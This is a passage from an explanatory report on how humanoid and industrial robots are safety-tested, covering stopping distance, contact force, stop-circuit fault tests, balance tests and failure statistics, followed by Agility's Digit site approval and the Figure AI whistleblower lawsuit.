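| 1.5 radians per second | 10 kg | 0.6 m | 12 cm |

Testing only the empty arm would underestimate the worst case by a third. For a joint that lifts, the direction of motion also matters. If a shoulder brake produces 300 N·m and gravity pulls on the arm with 200 N·m, the net torque slowing the arm is 500 N·m on its way up but only 100 N·m on its way down, so the braking distance is five times as long going down.

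Identical tests give slightly different stopping distances. After ten stops, there is a one-in-eleven chance that the next will be longer than all of them, even if the brake has not worn. Designers therefore add a margin to the longest distance they measured.

The 2025 edition also lists functions that limit stopping time and distance. A robot with such a function continuously calculates its stopping distance and slows down before that distance exceeds a set limit. The calculation depends on the payload entered. If the setting is 2 kg but the arm in the table is carrying 10 kg, the calculated stopping distance is 28 cm and the actual distance is 38 cm. A thorough test should include a payload setting that is too low.

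### Contact force

To measure how hard a robot hits, testers let it strike a device that imitates part of the body. ISO/PAS 5672, a specification from 2023, describes the method, and ISO 10218-2:2025 contains the limits. The device has a force sensor, a layer of rubbery padding and a spring as stiff as the body part it imitates. A pressure-sensitive film or mat on top shows whether an edge concentrates the force.

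The tester clamps the device where the robot could hit someone and runs the real program with the real tool. The highest force in the first half second counts as the bump, and the force that remains afterwards counts as the squeeze.

Suppose the device imitates a hand, and the force peaks at 240 N before settling at 160 N. The peak is below the bump limit of 280 N, but the sustained force is above the squeeze limit of 140 N, so the robot fails. Slowing the robot down would lower the peak but wouldn't fix the sustained force. The programmer has to reduce the motor torque or make the arm back away after contact.

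A clamped device cannot recoil as a free hand would, so under the contact model an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg hits it about four times as hard. The difference for a chest is only about 12%. The tester can correct for this or mount the device on a sliding carriage with the mass of the body part. The clamped reading is correct if the robot could trap the hand against a table.

The method suits a fixed arm because its hand crosses a worker's space at a few known points, but a household humanoid could hit any part of anyone's body from almost any direction. Prather and Keller add that the contact limits are for planned collaboration and generally do not cover chance collisions with bystanders. They also say that nobody yet knows what limits would suit a humanoid.

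### Faults in the stop circuit

Pressing the stop button shows that the circuit works now, but not that it would still work if a part failed. ISO 13849-2, the standard for validating safety circuits, combines design analysis with tests in which engineers deliberately create faults.

| Fault | How the tester creates it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Broken wire | unplug one channel | the robot stops at once |
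| Short circuit within a channel | bridge its two wires, then press the button | the other channel stops the robot, and the reset stays blocked |
| Short circuit between channels | join a wire from each | test pulses reveal the fault and the robot stops |
| Stuck contactor | hold one of the two closed, then press the button | the other cuts the power, and the robot will not restart |
| Lost remote | switch the remote off | the robot stops when the heartbeat times out |
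| Crashed main computer | halt its program, then press the button | the safety controller stops the robot by itself |

Engineers can't test every combination of faults this way. A circuit with 40 possible faults has 780 pairs, so they have to rule most of them out by analysis. The standard also lets designers exclude some faults if they can justify it. For instance, they may exclude a short circuit between the two channels if the channels run through separate protected cables, because a short is then very unlikely.

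Some faults appear only when several buttons share a circuit. Suppose button A has a short circuit in one channel. When someone presses it, the relay detects that only one channel has opened and blocks the reset. A worker then presses and releases button B, a working button on the same wires. The relay registers a normal press on both channels and may clear the fault, although button A still has only one working channel. Engineers call this fault masking, and a tester who tries each button only once would miss it.

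Circuits also fail after they leave the factory, so owners have to repeat the function test. For a single channel without automatic monitoring, the average chance that it is out of order when someone needs it is about

chance of a dead stop ≈ failure rate × test interval / 2

The channel in the section on emergency stops had a dangerous failure rate of 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

| Time between tests | Average chance that the stop is dead |
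|---|---|
| A day | 1 in 22,000 |
| A month | 1 in 720 |
| A year | 1 in 60 |
| Ten years without a test | about 1 in 7 |

A household may never press the stop button before an emergency, so a robot could prompt its owner to test it every month. The owner can test a robot arm while it is stationary, which reduces brake wear but does not check the stopping distance. A humanoid may have to sit down or hang from a frame before the test.

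### Stability tests for walking robots

A fault test on a walking robot also has to show whether the robot stays upright. Prather and Keller's report for the IEEE Humanoid Study Group proposes six example tests for a factory robot that picks up, carries and puts down simple loads.

| Test | What the robot faces | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Static balance | pushes and pulls while it stands on flat, sloping or uneven ground | strongest push it withstands, sway, recovery time |
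| Walking | slopes, uneven ground and obstacles | speed, variation between steps, stumbles and falls |
| Carrying | loads of different weight, size and balance | greatest load, stability margin, share of runs with a fall |
| Handling objects | forces from picking, placing and assembling | accuracy, time, stability margin |
| Fall recovery | a deliberate loss of balance or a fall | impact force, final pose, share of successful recoveries |
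| Contact with a person | handing over an object or guiding someone | forces, stability margin, the person's ratings of comfort and safety |

To compare robots, testers need a repeatable push, which they can get by swinging a weight at each robot. A 10 kg weight that drops 20 cm as it swings hits at about 2 m/s. If the weight stops completely when it hits a 57 kg robot, the robot starts moving at 0.35 m/s, just below the speed at which the locked robot in the earlier example would tip over its toes.

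The stability margin measures how close the robot came to falling. It is the distance from the capture point, which is the landing spot in the earlier formula for a recovery step, to the edge of the support polygon. The capture point lies *v* × √(*h*/*g*) ahead of the centre of mass, where *v* is the body's speed and *h* is the height of the centre of mass. With *h* at 0.9 m and the toes 12 cm ahead of the centre of mass, a robot moving at 0.3 m/s has a margin of 3 cm. At 0.5 m/s the margin is −3 cm, so the robot has to take a step.

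Such a figure describes only one instant. Prather and Keller argue that a useful measure for walking must also predict how the planned movement will affect the robot's balance. Some controllers already check that the next footstep could still bring the robot to rest. The study group calls this a minimum condition for stability, because it doesn't show how much more disturbance the robot could take.

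None of the six tests specifically covers an emergency stop in mid-step, though the fall test could include one. The result can depend heavily on when in the step the stop is pressed. Suppose each step takes 0.6 seconds and the robot falls only if the stop arrives during one particular twentieth of a second. Each random press then has a one in twelve chance of revealing the problem, and a tester needs 35 presses for a 95% chance of finding it. Triggering the stop at 12 evenly spaced moments in the step finds it in 12 tests. Repeating those tests for every combination of three speeds, three loads and four floor surfaces brings the total to 432.

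A loose safety line can catch the robot in these tests, but then testers can't measure where it would have landed or how hard. Letting it fall to the ground provides both measurements but may break the robot, so a manufacturer will want as few real falls as possible.

According to Prather and Keller, no standards body had published a test method specifically for humanoids as of September 2025. Subcommittee F45.06 of ASTM International, an American standards organisation, was still developing performance tests for legged robots. Another ASTM group has published more than 20 test methods for emergency-response robots, which testers regularly use on four-legged robots. Many of these methods would suit humanoids with some changes. EUROBench, a five-year European research project, also produced tests for balance and for handling objects, but none had become part of a standard.

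Performance tests could later supply the pass marks for safety standards such as the draft ISO/CD 25785-1. The study group suggests setting these marks according to where the robot works. A robot that works among the public might need to withstand harder pushes than one in a factory with trained staff, but could be less precise with its hands.

### What a clean record proves

If a robot makes 300 controlled stops without a fall, it may still fall once in every 100 stops. Suppose its true chance of falling is *p* per stop. The probability of *n* stops without a fall is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A robot that bad would therefore pass the whole series about one time in twenty, and statisticians say that the test shows a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. For other large numbers of trials without a failure,

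upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / number of trials

| Stops without a fall | Failure rate shown, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | below 10% |
| 300 | below 1% |
| 3,000 | below 0.1% |
| 375,000 | below 1 in 125,000 |

The last row is the target calculated earlier for a humanoid that makes one controlled stop per shift. At one stop a minute, day and night, the test would take about 260 days. If the robot fell once, the tester would need about 590,000 stops in total, with no second fall, to show the same rate.

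The same rule applies to hours of operation. A stop function has to run for about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to show that its rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, which would take a single robot roughly 340 years. A fleet of 1,000 robots could do it in four months of continuous work, but the people around them would be exposed to any failures during the test. If the true rate were ten times the limit, they would face about 30 dangerous failures in that time.

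These calculations assume that the trials resemble real use and that the robot stays the same throughout. A software update that changes how the robot walks weakens the earlier evidence. A company that replaced its walking program every month would need more than 4,000 robots running continuously to collect 3 million hours on each version.

### Why circuits can pass on paper and balance cannot

Engineers avoid a 340-year test of a stop circuit by testing its parts. A contactor wears out mainly through switching, so a laboratory can switch a batch of them once a second until some fail. Suppose 10% have failed dangerously after 1.3 million operations, which takes about 15 days. In a machine that switches its contactor 40,000 times a year, the average time to a dangerous failure is then

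1,300,000 / (0.1 × 40,000) = 325 years

or about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. The engineer then combines such figures for the whole circuit, as in the section on emergency stops. The fault tests then confirm that the circuit behaves as the analysis assumes. This works because circuits are simple, their parts fail in well-known ways, and the same contactor has a record in thousands of other machines.

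A learned balance program has no parts that wear out, but it may fail every time the robot steps on a loose rug while carrying a tray, and never otherwise. Its failure rate then depends on how often that happens in the household, which no component test can measure.

Testing the program in simulation is faster. A data centre that simulates 1,000 robots at ten times real speed collects 3 million hours in under two weeks. But if the simulator gets the friction of a wet floor wrong, all of those hours contain the same error. Engineers therefore still have to run some of the expensive real tests to compare simulated falls with real ones.

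Prather and Keller accept that nobody can write a test for every combination of task, floor and disturbance, and that no one has proved that a humanoid which does well in standard tests will do well at work. They therefore want tests showing that the robot can do a task safely, and then a guarantee that its controller will either keep it in conditions where this holds or change its plan. Such a guarantee is harder to check for controllers that learn or plan far ahead, because their risks are difficult to work out. The separate crouching program suggested earlier would be easier to analyse, though it too would need testing on real floors.

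### What Digit's field approval covers

Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* announced that the humanoid Digit had passed a safety inspection at an e-commerce company's fulfilment centre in late 2025. The company's *The Latest From Agility* dates the announcement to 24 November. The inspectors came from a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory, a private laboratory that the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, recognises as competent to test products.

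The company says such inspections check for mechanical, electric shock and interaction hazards on site. It says the approval allowed Digit to move from one warehouse job to another, handling totes for reuse. In the announcement, Agility also lists standards it considers a foundation for humanoids, including ISO 10218 and ISO 13849, but doesn't claim that the laboratory certified Digit to each of them.

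Agility Robotics acknowledges that these evaluations apply to one site, yet calls the robot a "regulatory-approved asset". This is an overstatement, because OSHA recognises the laboratory but does not itself approve robots. The announcement does not name the laboratory or mention balance, falls or stops in mid-step. Agility kept its deployed robots behind barriers, so a robot could pass such an inspection without being safe to stand beside.

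The approval is useful evidence that outside inspectors found one working installation acceptable. But it came before Digit 5, whose system for detecting people still needs an outside assessment.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

Three days before Agility's announcement, safety engineer Robert Gruendel sued his former employer, Figure AI, another American humanoid maker. He filed the complaint on 21 November 2025 in a federal court in northern California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him for warning executives that its robots were dangerous.

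Landymore, in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs That New Robot Could*, quotes claims from Gruendel's complaint about impact tests on the Figure 02 robot. Gruendel says the robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with twenty times the force that causes pain. He estimated the force at more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and left a gash 6 mm deep in a steel refrigerator door.

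The claim about pain is physically plausible. In the contact model, force rises in proportion to speed, and a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg reaches the forehead's pain limit at 0.19 m/s. It would reach twenty times that force at about 3.8 m/s, close to the 3.6 m/s of the swinging arm in the section on speed. But the force in newtons depends on which limit Gruendel used. For example, it is 2,600 N if he used the forehead limit and 5,600 N if he used the bump limit for the chest. Outsiders cannot check his estimate for the skull without knowing the test set-up.

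Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post summarising the complaint, lists the emergency stop's certification among the safety features that Figure allegedly removed or downgraded. Employees allegedly stood near the robots without barriers, training or reliable stop controls. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a note by a French law firm, reports that Gruendel had advised the company in writing to keep a certified emergency stop. It also reports his allegation that Figure had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses. If that is true, Figure would have lacked the data to estimate how often its robots failed dangerously.

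Figure denies the allegations. Landymore reports that a spokesperson told CNBC the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says that he had received a raise and a good review a few weeks before his dismissal on 2 September 2025, and that Figure attributed the dismissal to a change in business direction. Figure had not filed a response in court when Mike Kalil wrote his post. None of these accounts reports a ruling on the allegations.

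The case may never settle how dangerous the robot is, because the court could decide why Figure dismissed Gruendel without deciding whether his force measurements were right. According to DDG, California law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation, and presumes retaliation if the employer dismisses them within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions. Figure can try to rebut that presumption.
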